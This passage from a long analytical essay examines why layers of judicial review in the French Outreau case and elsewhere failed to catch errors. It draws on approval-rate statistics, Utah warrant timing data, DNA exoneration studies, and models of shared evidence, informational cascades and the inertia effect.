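The change in the detention judge's status took longest. Viout's group asked for permanent detention judges in 2005, because courts often rotated the job among several people. An organic law of August 2016 required detention judges to be appointed in the same way as investigating judges from September 2017, so the head of a court can no longer simply give the role to someone else. In September 2024, a reform removed the detention of foreigners, which had taken up Rubantel's mornings at Boulogne, from the detention judge's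 formal duties, although the same person may still do both jobs in a small court.

These measures give detention judges more independence and perhaps more time, but they do not require a judge to write down what in the file counts against the accusation. In 2025 cases still went through the same stages as in 2001, and every reviewer still worked from the investigating judge's file.

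## Approval rates in other detention and warrant reviews

In their initial detention decisions, the detention judges at Boulogne were about as compliant as judges elsewhere in France. Burgaud asked them to detain eighteen suspects, the seventeen who later stood trial and François Mourmand. They approved 94 per cent of his requests, refusing only the one for Karine Duchochois. Judges across France approved 91 or 92 per cent at the time, and at that rate they would have refused one or two of the eighteen.

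### First detentions across France

Houillon's report for the Assemblée nationale includes the justice ministry's counts for the detention judges' first four years. The confirmation rate is the share of requests for a first detention that the judges approved.

| Year | Requests | People jailed | People left free | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 21,242 | 19,534 | 1,708 | 92.0% |
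| 2002 | 26,099 | 23,787 | 2,312 | 91.1% |
| 2003 | 26,684 | 24,002 | 2,682 | 89.9% |
| 2004 | 26,542 | 23,800 | 2,742 | 89.7% |

The table leaves out extensions and release requests, which made up most of the detention decisions in the Outreau case. The judges at Boulogne granted every extension, but Houillon gives no national rate for comparison.

Houillon also asked the ministry how often investigation chambers confirmed appealed decisions, but it did not know. He found this surprising and urged the ministry to start counting. His own figure of 60 confirmations in 67 rulings covers only seven suspects in one case, so it cannot be used as a national rate. Nord-Wagner (2007), in *La détention provisoire*, wrote that the chambers endorsed decisions almost systematically, but she gave no percentage.

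The ministry does not seem to have published a newer confirmation rate for either body. In April 2024 its inspectorate, the Inspection générale de la justice, reported in *Structure et durées de la détention provisoire* that the courts' statistical tools still had no module for detention, supervision and similar measures, and recommended building one. The report also described congested investigation chambers, much as Viout had almost twenty years earlier.

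The closest recent figures are in the Ministère de la justice's *Le juge d'instruction* (2024). Of the people whom investigating judges sent for trial in 2023, 18 per cent were in detention, 43 per cent were under judicial supervision and 38 per cent were free without conditions. A third of those going before an assize court or one of the newer departmental criminal courts were in detention. These percentages show people's status at the end of an inquiry, not how many detention requests judges had refused during it.

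Even a new confirmation rate would be hard to compare with the one for 2004. According to the Inspection générale de la justice, about half of remand prisoners now enter jail through fast-track trials. Investigating judges receive only a small share of criminal cases, mostly organised crime. Detention judges also have new duties, including reviewing prison conditions and the isolation of psychiatric patients, according to *Le juge des libertés et de la détention et ses nouvelles attributions* (2023), an issue of the journal of the magistrates' school (ENM).

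Comparisons between countries usually measure how much pre-trial detention is used, rather than how often judges approve requests for it. Nord-Wagner cites figures ranging from 39% in Belgium and the Netherlands to just under 20% in Germany and 19% in the United Kingdom. A country whose judges approve every request can still have a low figure if its prosecutors seldom request detention.

### What a rate of nine in ten can mean

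In 2003 and 2004 the French authorities also decided several hundred claims for compensation from people who had been in pre-trial detention. They paid in 90 per cent of cases in 2003 and 91 per cent in 2004, almost exactly the rate at which detention judges approved detention. The law entitles people to full compensation once their acquittal or the dismissal of their case is final, and anyone else has little reason to apply, so the high rate is not a sign of deference.

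Rubantel made the same point about detention when she told the commission that prosecutors and investigating judges had already filtered out the weaker requests.

Suspects are screened to some extent before detention. According to the Ministère de la justice (2026), an investigating judge can place a person under formal investigation only if serious or concordant evidence makes guilt plausible. Many people placed under formal investigation are never jailed. The French investigations that ended in 2004 involved 50,076 people under formal investigation and 20,513 detention measures, or about 41 measures per hundred people.

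When an investigating judge drops weak cases before requesting detention, a careful detention judge can have the same approval rate as a careless one elsewhere. Suppose the police bring in 100 suspects, and the case for detention is strong for 60 and weak for 40. In one court, the investigating judge drops 35 of the weak cases and requests detention for the remaining 65 suspects. The detention judge reads every file, approves the 60 strong requests and refuses the 5 weak ones, for an approval rate of about 92%. In another court, the investigating judge requests detention for all 100 suspects. The detention judge barely looks at the files and approves 92 requests, 32 of them weak, so the approval rate is also 92%.

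Both detention judges have approved 92 per cent of requests, but the second has jailed 32 people on weak cases and the first has jailed none. A careful judge's approval rate may rise over time, because investigating judges learn which requests will fail and stop making them.

The national figures give Rubantel some support. Detention judges received 5,300 more requests in 2004 than in 2001 and refused 1,034 more. If the extra requests were ones that investigating judges would previously have dropped, and detention judges treated the rest as before, then they refused about a fifth of the extra requests, compared with 8 per cent of all requests in 2001. A higher refusal rate is to be expected if weaker requests were reaching detention judges and they noticed. But the ministry did not record how strong any request was, and on the same assumptions the judges still approved about four-fifths of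 the weaker ones.

Her argument fits the Outreau case badly, because Burgaud requested detention for every person he placed under formal investigation. The national figure of 41 per hundred includes much less serious offences, so nobody would expect him to match it in a child rape case. Still, he screened out no one at the stage when the detention judge was relying on him to do so. Any screening he did came earlier, when he chose whom to place under investigation, and Sandrine Lavier's lawyer questioned that choice at the time.

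A judge may also approve a detention request because the alternative is more trouble. Nord-Wagner observed that it was often easier to jail someone than to arrange supervision, especially at a weekend or late in the day. The Inspection générale de la justice similarly wrote in 2024 that judges sometimes chose detention by default because they lacked complete and verified information about the suspect. A judge who does this may not particularly trust the investigating judge or think the request is strong.

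Applicants also screen their requests more carefully when applying takes more work. Lacombe's request in Wiel's case took little work because he copied the prosecutor's reasons. In the United States, police officers used to apply for search warrants in person and answer the judge's questions. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that this inconvenience discouraged officers from applying unless they were confident of their grounds. Many states now let officers apply from a phone.

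### Search warrants in Utah

Utah has one of these electronic systems, which records to the second when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study roughly 33,500 applications that 119 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. Each application contains an affidavit, the officer's sworn account of the facts. The judge must decide whether the affidavit establishes probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The person whose home or phone the police want to search takes no part, so the judge sees only the police's side.

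The judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. Counting withdrawn applications as failures lowers the rates to 90 and 97 per cent. About seven in ten of the applications that failed at first were approved after officers resubmitted them. A refusal therefore usually delayed a search rather than preventing it, though some officers may have used the delay to fix a real defect.

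Half of all reviews took three minutes or less, and more than a tenth took no longer than a minute. These times are upper limits, because the clock also ran while a judge edited the warrant or dealt with an interruption. Reviews were also quick long before electronic warrants became widespread. In a 1985 study, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

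The median approval took two minutes and fifty seconds, which is long enough for a judge to have read the facts of a typical case. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. But only about half of those words concerned the facts, and the rest was standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. A judge who knew the form could go straight to the facts and read them in about two minutes.

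The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The authors read 40 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search that let officers enter without knocking. The officer's justification was nearly 2,700 words long, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

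Duplicate applications did not explain the speed. Officers often file several nearly identical applications for members of one group, but the median approval was slightly faster when similar affidavits were removed. The length of an affidavit had almost no simple correlation with the time a judge spent on it. After controlling for the type of warrant, the judge's background and other factors, each additional 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review.

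Judges took a median of nearly seven minutes to refuse a warrant, more than twice as long as to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues think this is because judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the difference may be clerical, because judges have to give a reason for refusing, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically. Rubantel had complained of a similar burden in France.

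The researchers also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. Most seemed justified, as they had expected, but several had very weak grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from two people, but stated no facts connecting DNA to the investigation. The researchers do not give an overall error rate, and they could not read the refused applications because the state agencies had not kept them. The sample is good evidence that judges sometimes approved bad applications, but it does not show how many bad applications they refused.

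Differences between judges are the clearest sign that the result did not depend on the file alone. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80 per cent. Sorting by the police could not explain this gap if the judges drew on the same pool of applications, but the pools may have differed. Judges reviewed applications in shifts of a week to a month, and officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Lenient judges may therefore have received more of the weak applications, in which case the true gap between judges was wider than the gap in their approval rates.

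### Appeals by people whom DNA later cleared

No one knows how many of the Utah applications deserved approval, but DNA tests have shown that courts wrongly convicted a small group of American prisoners. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, between 1989 and April 2007. All had been convicted of rape or murder, all but nine of them at trial. Witnesses had wrongly identified 79 per cent of them, and 16 per cent had falsely confessed.

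Courts had issued written decisions on later challenges in about two-thirds of these cases, so Garrett could examine how judges treated innocent people before anyone had the DNA results. The judges overturned 14 per cent of the convictions, or 9 per cent excluding death-penalty cases, which receive closer scrutiny.

To find out whether courts treated innocent prisoners differently from others, Garrett paired each exonerated prisoner with a randomly chosen case from the same state and period, involving the same charges but no DNA test. Courts overturned 10 per cent of convictions in the comparison group, again excluding death-penalty cases, compared with 9 per cent among the exonerated prisoners. That difference is too small to mean anything, so the courts did not pick out the innocent on appeal.

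The Outreau case allows a crude version of the same comparison. Before the trial, reviewers released one of the four people whose convictions stand and four of the twelve jailed people whom the courts later acquitted. The groups are too small for the difference between a quarter and a third to mean much. Release also depended on things other than guilt, such as Alain Marécaux's failing health.

Garrett's result probably exaggerates how often appeals fail innocent people. Prisoners whom an appeal court had permanently freed did not need a DNA test years later, so his sample of 200 leaves out the courts' clearest successes. The comparison group does not exclude people freed on appeal, though it may contain innocent people whom nobody has identified.

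The reasons for the judges' failure are also less clear. American appeal courts mostly examine whether the trial was lawful, and many of the prisoners never challenged the false evidence against them. Only half of those who had falsely confessed challenged the confession on appeal, and none of them won. No court overturned a conviction because of a challenge to an eyewitness. As at Outreau, the courts did not review some of the worst evidence because nobody asked them to.

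But in many cases the judges did weigh the evidence. When they found a legal error at the trial, they often refused a retrial because they considered the error harmless, given how much other evidence pointed to guilt. Sometimes they called that evidence "overwhelming", although the prisoner was innocent. Even this does not prove deference, because a judge who read the trial record with an open mind would have found the same confident witness in it and might have made the same mistake as the jury.

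### Tests that separate the explanations

Four kinds of test can help to show whether a high approval rate reflects good requests or poor review, though each has a different limitation. Researchers can study cases where the person is known to be innocent, measure how long judges spend on review, assign files to judges at random, or plant errors in the files. Garrett's study used the first test and the Utah study used the second. Neither used random assignment or planted errors, and the French confirmation rates don't come from any of the four tests.

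| Evidence | Correct answer known | Files assigned by lot | Errors planted | Time recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French confirmation rates, 2001 to 2004 | No | No | No | No |
| Utah search warrants | No | No | No | Yes |
| Appeals by people cleared by DNA | Yes | No | No | No |

Time records can show that a judge did not read everything, as with the warrant that took 46 seconds, but they cannot show whether a slower judge thought independently or a fast one reached the wrong result.

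Assigning files to judges at random would deal with sorting directly. Suppose one judge approved 98 per cent of requests and a colleague in the same court approved 80 per cent. Apart from chance differences, both would have received the same mix of strong and weak requests, so the outcome of at least 18 requests in every hundred would depend on which judge reviewed them. Researchers could not tell from the gap which judge was right, and there would be no gap if all the judges in a court deferred equally.

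Some French courts may already come close to this. Houillon's report for the Assemblée nationale describes larger courts where, staffing permitting, five detention judges took turns by the week or the day. In some of them, whichever judge was on duty dealt with the file. A researcher could compare those judges' decisions after checking whether investigating judges timed their requests to suit the rota, as officers in Utah did.

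The most direct way to test whether judges catch errors would be to put a known contradiction into a file, such as an alibi that the police had confirmed, and count how many judges noticed it. Doing this with a real detainee would be indefensible, so such tests would mostly have to be laboratory experiments with invented cases. A court could do it with search warrants, though, by adding fictitious applications to the queue and making sure that no officer acted on them.

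France could also test its detention judges without an experiment, by comparing their decisions with how the cases ended. If the judges examine the evidence, they should refuse detention more often for people whom the courts later clear than for people whom they later convict. In 2006 the ministry could not supply the figures for this comparison. It counted 599 dismissals among people who had been in pre-trial detention, in investigations that ended in 2004, but it could not say how many former detainees had been acquitted at trial. Jean-Marie Delarue, who chaired the national commission that monitors pre-trial detention, asked only about people who were still in jail when a court acquitted them. The courts' administration counted about 300 and the prison service nearly 400.

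## Why extra reviewers may add little: models of repeated review

This section uses mathematical models to show how much protection each extra reviewer adds under different assumptions, because court statistics cannot show why reviewers agree. Nobody has measured how accurate French detention judges are, so the percentages in the models are illustrative and are not estimates for Outreau. But the models predict different patterns of decisions, which can be checked against the record.

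### Shared errors

Suppose three judges review a wrongful detention one after another. Any of them can end it, but each misses the mistake half the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's failure makes the next judge's no more likely, all three miss the mistake in 12.5 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Now suppose that in 40 per cent of cases no judge can detect the flaw from the file, perhaps because the minutes leave out a leading question. In the other 60 per cent the flaw is visible, and each judge independently misses it one time in six. Each judge still misses the flaw half the time, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But all three now miss it in 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³, or about 40.3 per cent, of cases.

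With *n* reviewers, the failure rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)ⁿ. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the 0.4, so the rate always stays above 40 per cent.

| Reviewers | All miss the mistake, independent errors | All miss the mistake, shared file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.0% |

A single judge's record would look the same in both columns, so a researcher would have to compare several judges on the same cases to see the difference. Once one judge has missed the flaw, the next misses it 50 per cent of the time when errors are independent and 83 per cent of the time when the judges share a file.

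Adding independent reviewers also makes it more likely that a dangerous suspect will be freed. If each judge wrongly frees one dangerous suspect in ten, three independent judges will between them free 27 per cent of such suspects. The French legislature accepted that risk by ordinarily letting either the investigating judge or the detention judge end a detention.

The same arithmetic applies when one group of judges reviews a case repeatedly. The investigation chamber refused all 129 release requests that Wiel filed between the close of the inquiry and the trial. If each ruling had been an independent review with a 5 per cent chance of release, the chance of 129 refusals in a row would have been about one in 750. His chances may have been much lower than 5 per cent, but more plausibly the rulings were not independent, because a handful of judges kept reviewing nearly the same file. Judges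 should repeat a ruling that was right the first time, but if the first refusal was wrong, another 128 reviews by the same judges were unlikely to correct it.

### Condorcet's theorem

The idea that more judges make fewer mistakes has a mathematical basis, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* traces to the French mathematician Condorcet. In 1785 he studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that all voters have the same chance, above one half, of being right and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be. For example, if each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right in 78 per cent of cases and a majority of eleven in 92 per cent.

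Judges who have all read the same file do not meet the independence condition. Dietrich and List (2002) model this situation in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror receives a separate clue about the truth. Dietrich and List instead assume that all jurors see the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. They also assume that each juror agrees more than half the time with an ideal reader, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the truth.

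They prove that as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader. The chance that the majority is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. If the evidence is misleading in one case in five, no jury can be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however large or skilled.

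The published version, *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), adds that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that the evidence points the right way nine times in ten. If a thousand jurors all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is still at most 90 per cent, because their agreement shows only which way the evidence points. A court that wanted to be 95 per cent sure would need better evidence.

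Éric Dupond-Moretti, one of the defence lawyers, told the parliamentary commission that sixty magistrates had seen the Outreau file and nobody had raised the alarm. On this model, because they all relied on the same file, their agreement was no more reliable than the file itself.

The model fits the parts of the case that the file did not show. Neither one appeal judge nor fifty could tell from the minutes whether Burgaud had suggested the Legrands' name to Badaoui. But the model also predicts that a large group of competent readers will reach the best available reading of the evidence. At Outreau that reading would have included serious doubts, because the file recorded Martel's golf competition, the cyst on the elder Legrand's face and the Belgian police report. In the example with the shared file, all three reviewers miss a *visible* flaw in only one of 216 cases. Far more than three judges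 had access to the contradictions at Outreau, yet most of the accused stayed in jail.

Something besides the gaps in the file must therefore have led the judges to the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that any common influence on voters can undermine their independence, even one unrelated to the evidence, such as a hot room. The Outreau judges shared several such influences: the press coverage, the caseload and a habit of treating denial as a danger.

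Dietrich and Spiekermann also note that people who are usually right may be usually wrong about a particular kind of problem, in which case adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each judge has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing through a certain kind of false accusation, a majority of three judges has a 22 per cent chance. Larger groups can still do better on average across all cases, provided that easy problems are at least as common as problems that are hard to the same degree, so one disaster like Outreau is not an argument against larger benches in general.

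A group can also lose its advantage by following a leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by Boland in which each voter either copies an opinion leader or votes independently. When the leader is wrong, only the independent voters can be right. If a share *f* of voters copy him and the rest are right with probability *p*, the share of correct votes is (1 − *f*)*p*. A very large group outvotes a mistaken leader only if *f* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters who are right 70 per cent of the time, the limit is about 29 per cent, so a very large group in which a third follow the leader will repeat his mistakes.

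### When a rational judge ignores a doubt

Economists have shown that careful people who want only the right answer may still follow a leader, so judges who do so need not be lazy or timid. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A by 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the first person to choose has the only tip for A and goes there.

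The next person works out what that tip must have been. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. Each of them is in the same position as she was, and all 100 choose A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this process an informational cascade, in which people act the same way whatever their private information suggests. To apply their model to detention, suppose that half of all possible detentions are justified, and that an investigating judge, a detention judge and an appeal judge each form an impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each sees the earlier decisions but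 not the impressions behind them, and a judge who finds the two sides evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The investigating judge has only his own impression, so he follows it. Suppose he wants the suspect in jail. The detention judge approves if she has the same impression. If she has a doubt instead, it exactly cancels out his impression, and she tosses a coin.

The appeal judge now sees two decisions in favour of detention, but he has a doubt of his own. To decide rationally, he compares two probabilities:

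- If detention is justified, two approvals occur with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595. A judge forms a mistaken doubt with probability 0.3, so the combination has probability 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.179.
- If detention is unjustified, two approvals occur with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. A judge forms a correct doubt with probability 0.7, so the combination has probability 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.137.

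Detention still has about a 57% chance of being justified, so the judge approves it despite his doubt. Because his approval adds no information, every later judge reasons the same way.

The first two decisions therefore start a wrong cascade in 19.5 per cent of cases. In another 21 per cent they disagree, and the next two judges start again. Including the wrong cascades that begin later, the total is 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 24.7 per cent. An endless line of judges is right in 75.3 per cent of cases, only slightly better than one judge alone. A majority vote of eleven equally accurate judges who decided independently would be right in 92 per cent.

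Copying is even more likely when the first person to decide is better informed than the rest. Suppose the investigating judge is right 75 per cent of the time and everyone else 70 per cent. The detention judge then has reason to trust his judgment over her own, so she follows him even if she has doubts, and so does everyone after her. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the best-informed person to decide last, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise. A court can hardly arrange it, since the investigating judge knows the file best because he compiled it.

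### How well a cascade fits Outreau

Some doubts at Outreau disappeared in the way the model describes. Marlière told Burgaud that he would have run the confrontations differently, but later judges saw only Marlière's approvals. Secret deliberations have a similar effect, because outsiders cannot tell a two-to-one ruling from a unanimous one.

But the reviewing judges could read the evidence as well as one another's decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier decisions with people who see the information behind them. When people see that information, contrary information accumulates and eventually changes what they do.

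The model also predicts that cascades are fragile. A cascade rests on the information of the few people who decided first, however many join later, so a public clue weaker than one person's private impression can break it. Much stronger clues entered the Outreau file in 2002, including the younger Legrand's retraction and the Belgian police report. Reviewers released three people between May and August but kept eight others in jail until the trial. The releases also did not lead to a wave of others, though this is weaker evidence because the judges had to consider each person separately.

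Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity that arises because dissenters are punished or because people want to conform. Such conformity grows stronger as more people join in. The judges' persistence looks more like this than like a cascade. Philippe Lescène, Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, told the commission that investigation chambers usually stood by their investigating judges and covered for them. He was a defence lawyer with a grievance, but such loyalty would explain why new evidence changed so little.

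A cascade fits better if the judges had the whole file but time to read only part of it. A hurried judge may treat earlier rulings as a summary of the file, and contrary evidence cannot break the cascade if nobody reads it. Sylvie Karas's method was to check only the items that a colleague had cited, so she would have missed any evidence the colleague had left out.

Banerjee finds that a group can do better if the people who choose early cannot see one another's choices, because their choices then reveal what each of them knows. Detention judges reviewing a request necessarily know that the investigating judge wants the suspect in jail, but they could read the evidence and note their own view before reading his reasons.

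### When each reviewer relies on the others

The models so far assume that every reviewer makes the same effort however many others there are. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why this might not make the sites safer. One fault can defeat several guards at once, guards may slacken because others are on duty, and people who feel better protected may take more risks.

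Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards differ from spare machine parts because they affect one another's performance. He thought this applied to any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared faults. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how often real guards, let alone judges, behave this way.

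When several people are responsible for one result and nobody can see how hard each of them worked, each has a reason to do too little. Economists call this moral hazard in teams. The volunteer's dilemma, a small model from game theory, shows how it can cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose that any judge who reads the whole file will find the flaw, that every judge would regret a wrongful detention equally, and that reading the file is a quarter as unpleasant as that regret.

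In this model, adding judges makes it more likely that nobody reads the file. A judge who works alone always reads it, so no flaw gets through. With three judges, each is tempted to leave the reading to the others. A judge is indifferent between reading the file and skipping it when there is a one-in-four chance that neither of the other two will read it. That happens if each judge reads half the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that none of the three reads the file is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. With ten judges it rises to about 21 per cent, and it approaches 25 per cent as the number grows.

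The judges can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will read the file, as the chamber at Douai did when it gave each case to one judge. That made that judge responsible, but it could also mean that only one of the three judges on the bench had read the file closely.

The creation of the detention judge in 2001 is a rough test of whether people take more risks when someone else is checking. If investigating judges became less cautious because a colleague now had to approve detention, they should have sought it more readily. According to Houillon's report for the Assemblée nationale, detention measures fell from 37.9 per hundred people under formal investigation in 2000 to 32.6 in 2001. The rate then rose every year and reached 40.9 in 2004, higher than before the reform.

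We would expect that pattern if the new check made judges careful at first and complacent later, but it could also have other causes. The figures cover investigations that ended in each year, so the 2001 figures include many detentions that began under the old law. Investigating judges were also handling a shrinking share of all prosecutions, mostly the more complicated cases, and Parliament relaxed some limits on detention in September 2002.

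Some testimony from the Outreau case supports the idea that judges relied on one another. Rubantel spoke of trusting earlier screening, and Canivet described a judicial bureaucracy. But nobody observed the same judges with and without a second layer of review, so the record cannot show that any of them would have read more alone.

Overwork would produce much the same behaviour. If reading eight volumes in 48 hours is a greater burden on a judge than the regret he expects to feel about a mistake, he will skip the reading even when nobody else is checking. Neither explanation accounts for the July 2003 ruling, because the judges at Douai read the file closely before making it.

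### What the reviewer is asked to decide

A judge can read every page and still miss a false accusation if his task is to decide something else. Suppose that 100 people are wrongly in jail. Ten are held under orders that break a legal rule, and the other 90 under lawful orders that rely on false testimony. A perfect reviewer who asks only whether each order is lawful will free the first ten, and a second who asks the same question will free nobody else. As with the shared file, extra reviewers cannot reduce the failure rate below a fixed level, here 90 per cent, but this time the limit comes from the question they all ask rather than the evidence they all read.

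Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a law professor, told the commission that reviewing judges in other European systems also almost always endorsed what the prosecutor or the police requested. One reason, she said, was that judges usually checked whether a measure was lawful, which it nearly always was, and not whether it was justified. She warned that such review might leave the prosecutor or the police with all the real power.

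A reviewer may also look at the facts but step in only when the earlier judge has made an obvious mistake. Thierry Marembert thought investigation chambers worked this way. He contrasted them with trial courts, which listen to a prosecutor without necessarily agreeing.

This rule can waste good evidence. Suppose a judge starts with no view either way and his impression is right 70 per cent of the time. If he doubts a detention, he is 70 per cent sure that it is wrong. If he may overturn it only when he is 90 per cent sure, he has to approve it. Two more judges with independent doubts of the same strength, reviewing the case separately, will also approve it, and there will be no record that any of the three had doubts. If the three combined their doubts, they would be about 93 per cent sure that the detention was wrong, because the odds that it was wrong would be (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1.

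The judges' corrections at Outreau partly match this pattern. In July 2003 the chamber at Douai corrected an impossible date and a procedural slip, both of which were obvious without judging who was telling the truth. It left almost everything that depended on the accusers' credibility to the trial. Martel came to think that the appeal judges were not there to examine the substance of the case and so served little purpose.

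But the law gave the detention judge and the chamber more freedom than they usually used, as the releases of Christian and Roselyne Godard showed. The standard of review can explain why the Court of Cassation left Martel in jail, but the judges at Boulogne and Douai had largely limited their own review.

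## Experiments on judges who inherit someone else's case

Researchers can invent a case, give two groups of judges the same evidence and vary only what each group reads or decides beforehand. The Outreau case doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun it with reviewers who have not seen the earlier rulings. In German experiments in the 1980s, judges who had read the investigation file before an invented trial were more likely to convict, and they remembered less of what the witnesses said. In a later Swedish experiment, judges who had ordered a defendant's detention were more likely to find him guilty than judges who took over from a colleague.

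These results suggest that a fresh reviewer would help. But the experiments were small, and none reproduced the caseload or working relationships at Boulogne and Douai.

### German judges who read the file first

In Germany, a criminal court first reads the prosecution's file and decides whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. The same judges then try the case. Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, suspected that they could no longer hear the evidence with an open mind.

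Schünemann started from cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people find contradictions between their beliefs uncomfortable and try to remove them. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is probably guilty, and then a witness clears him. The judge can decide that the witness is unreliable, that other witnesses matter more, or that the defendant is probably innocent. Schünemann expected judges to choose the last option only when the new evidence was exceptionally strong. Psychologists call this the inertia effect, in which people overrate information that fits their earlier view and underrate information that contradicts it.

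In *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, a talk for defence lawyers on when to present evidence, Barton (1993) described three University of Mannheim experiments in which the researchers deliberately made the trial evidence ambiguous.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 judges | Whether the file they read before the trial was incriminating or ambiguous | Readers of the incriminating file convicted more often and felt surer of their verdict |
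| 34 trainee lawyers, who had all read the file | Whether a surprise defence witness appeared at the end | 80% convicted with the witness, 68% without |
| 35 judges and prosecutors | Whether they received the investigation file a few days before the trial | Those who had the file convicted significantly more often and remembered the defence witness less well |

Before reading the trial transcript, the 45 judges also had to say whether they would open the trial. Those with the incriminating file said yes more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reading the file from that of having already made a decision. The appeal judges at Douai were in a similar position in July 2003, when they sent the accused for trial after reading the file and refusing many requests for release.

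The surprise witness in the trainees' case accused the main prosecution witnesses of lying and of plotting against the defendant. Trainees who read his testimony rated those witnesses as *more* credible than the other trainees did. The difference in credibility was statistically significant, but the rise in convictions could easily be due to chance. With 34 participants, the percentages correspond to 12 of 15 trainees voting to convict in one group and 13 of 19 in the other, so two changed votes would have reversed the order.

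Some of the defence manuals that Barton quotes recommend holding evidence back to surprise the court, while others advise presenting it early, before the court makes up its mind. The experiment counts against holding it back. At Outreau, the younger Legrand was much like the late witness when he told Burgaud that Badaoui was putting innocent people in jail. By then she had been accusing people for a year, and the reviewing judges continued to rely on her.

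The judges and prosecutors who had received the file also credited the defence witness with statements he had never made. *A Teoria da Dissonância Cognitiva e a Imparcialidade do Juiz* (Cabral and Araújo, 2023) gives figures for Schünemann's work that probably come from this experiment. Every judge who knew the file convicted, while the others were divided. Those who knew the file correctly answered about 60 per cent of the questions on the witnesses' testimony, compared with about 70 per cent for the others.

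The memory test is more relevant to the reviewing judges at Outreau than the verdicts are. A German court is supposed to base its verdict on what it hears at the trial, so the file should not decide the outcome. The Outreau judges, however, were supposed to rely on the file, and a reader who has seen more evidence against a suspect may reasonably be more convinced. In the memory test, both groups had the same testimony in front of them, but those who already knew the prosecution's case took in less of it.

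Schünemann also tested whether it helped judges to question witnesses themselves. Asking questions made them more attentive, but the participants who had read the file asked the most questions and remembered less than the others. Cabral and Araújo conclude that these judges were looking for confirmation. The judges may also have asked more because the file gave them more to ask about, and the number of questions alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

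Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded that the judge should ideally conduct the trial actively but know nothing about the case beforehand. Neither Germany nor the United States had such a system. This arrangement would be hard to apply to pre-trial detention, because a judge at Boulogne who had not read the file could only have chosen between the prosecutor's word and the suspect's.

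### When the inertia effect is likely to appear

Barton accepted that reading the file gives a judge an early view of the defendant's guilt, but he doubted that this affects everyone on the bench. In German courts with several judges, usually only a minority have read the file. The lay judges have not read it and take no part in the decision to open the trial.

At Douai, too, one judge prepared each case. Unlike German lay judges, who can hear witnesses with an open mind, his two colleagues got much of what they knew about the case from his report, so they inherited his reading of the file along with the earlier decisions.

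Barton also pointed out that the Mannheim results depended on ambiguous evidence. In Bandilla's two experiments with the late defence witness, the witnesses were prison inmates, and the defence witness was a doubtful character. Barton thought the inertia effect would be weaker or impossible to measure where reliable evidence, such as forensic traces, pointed clearly one way.

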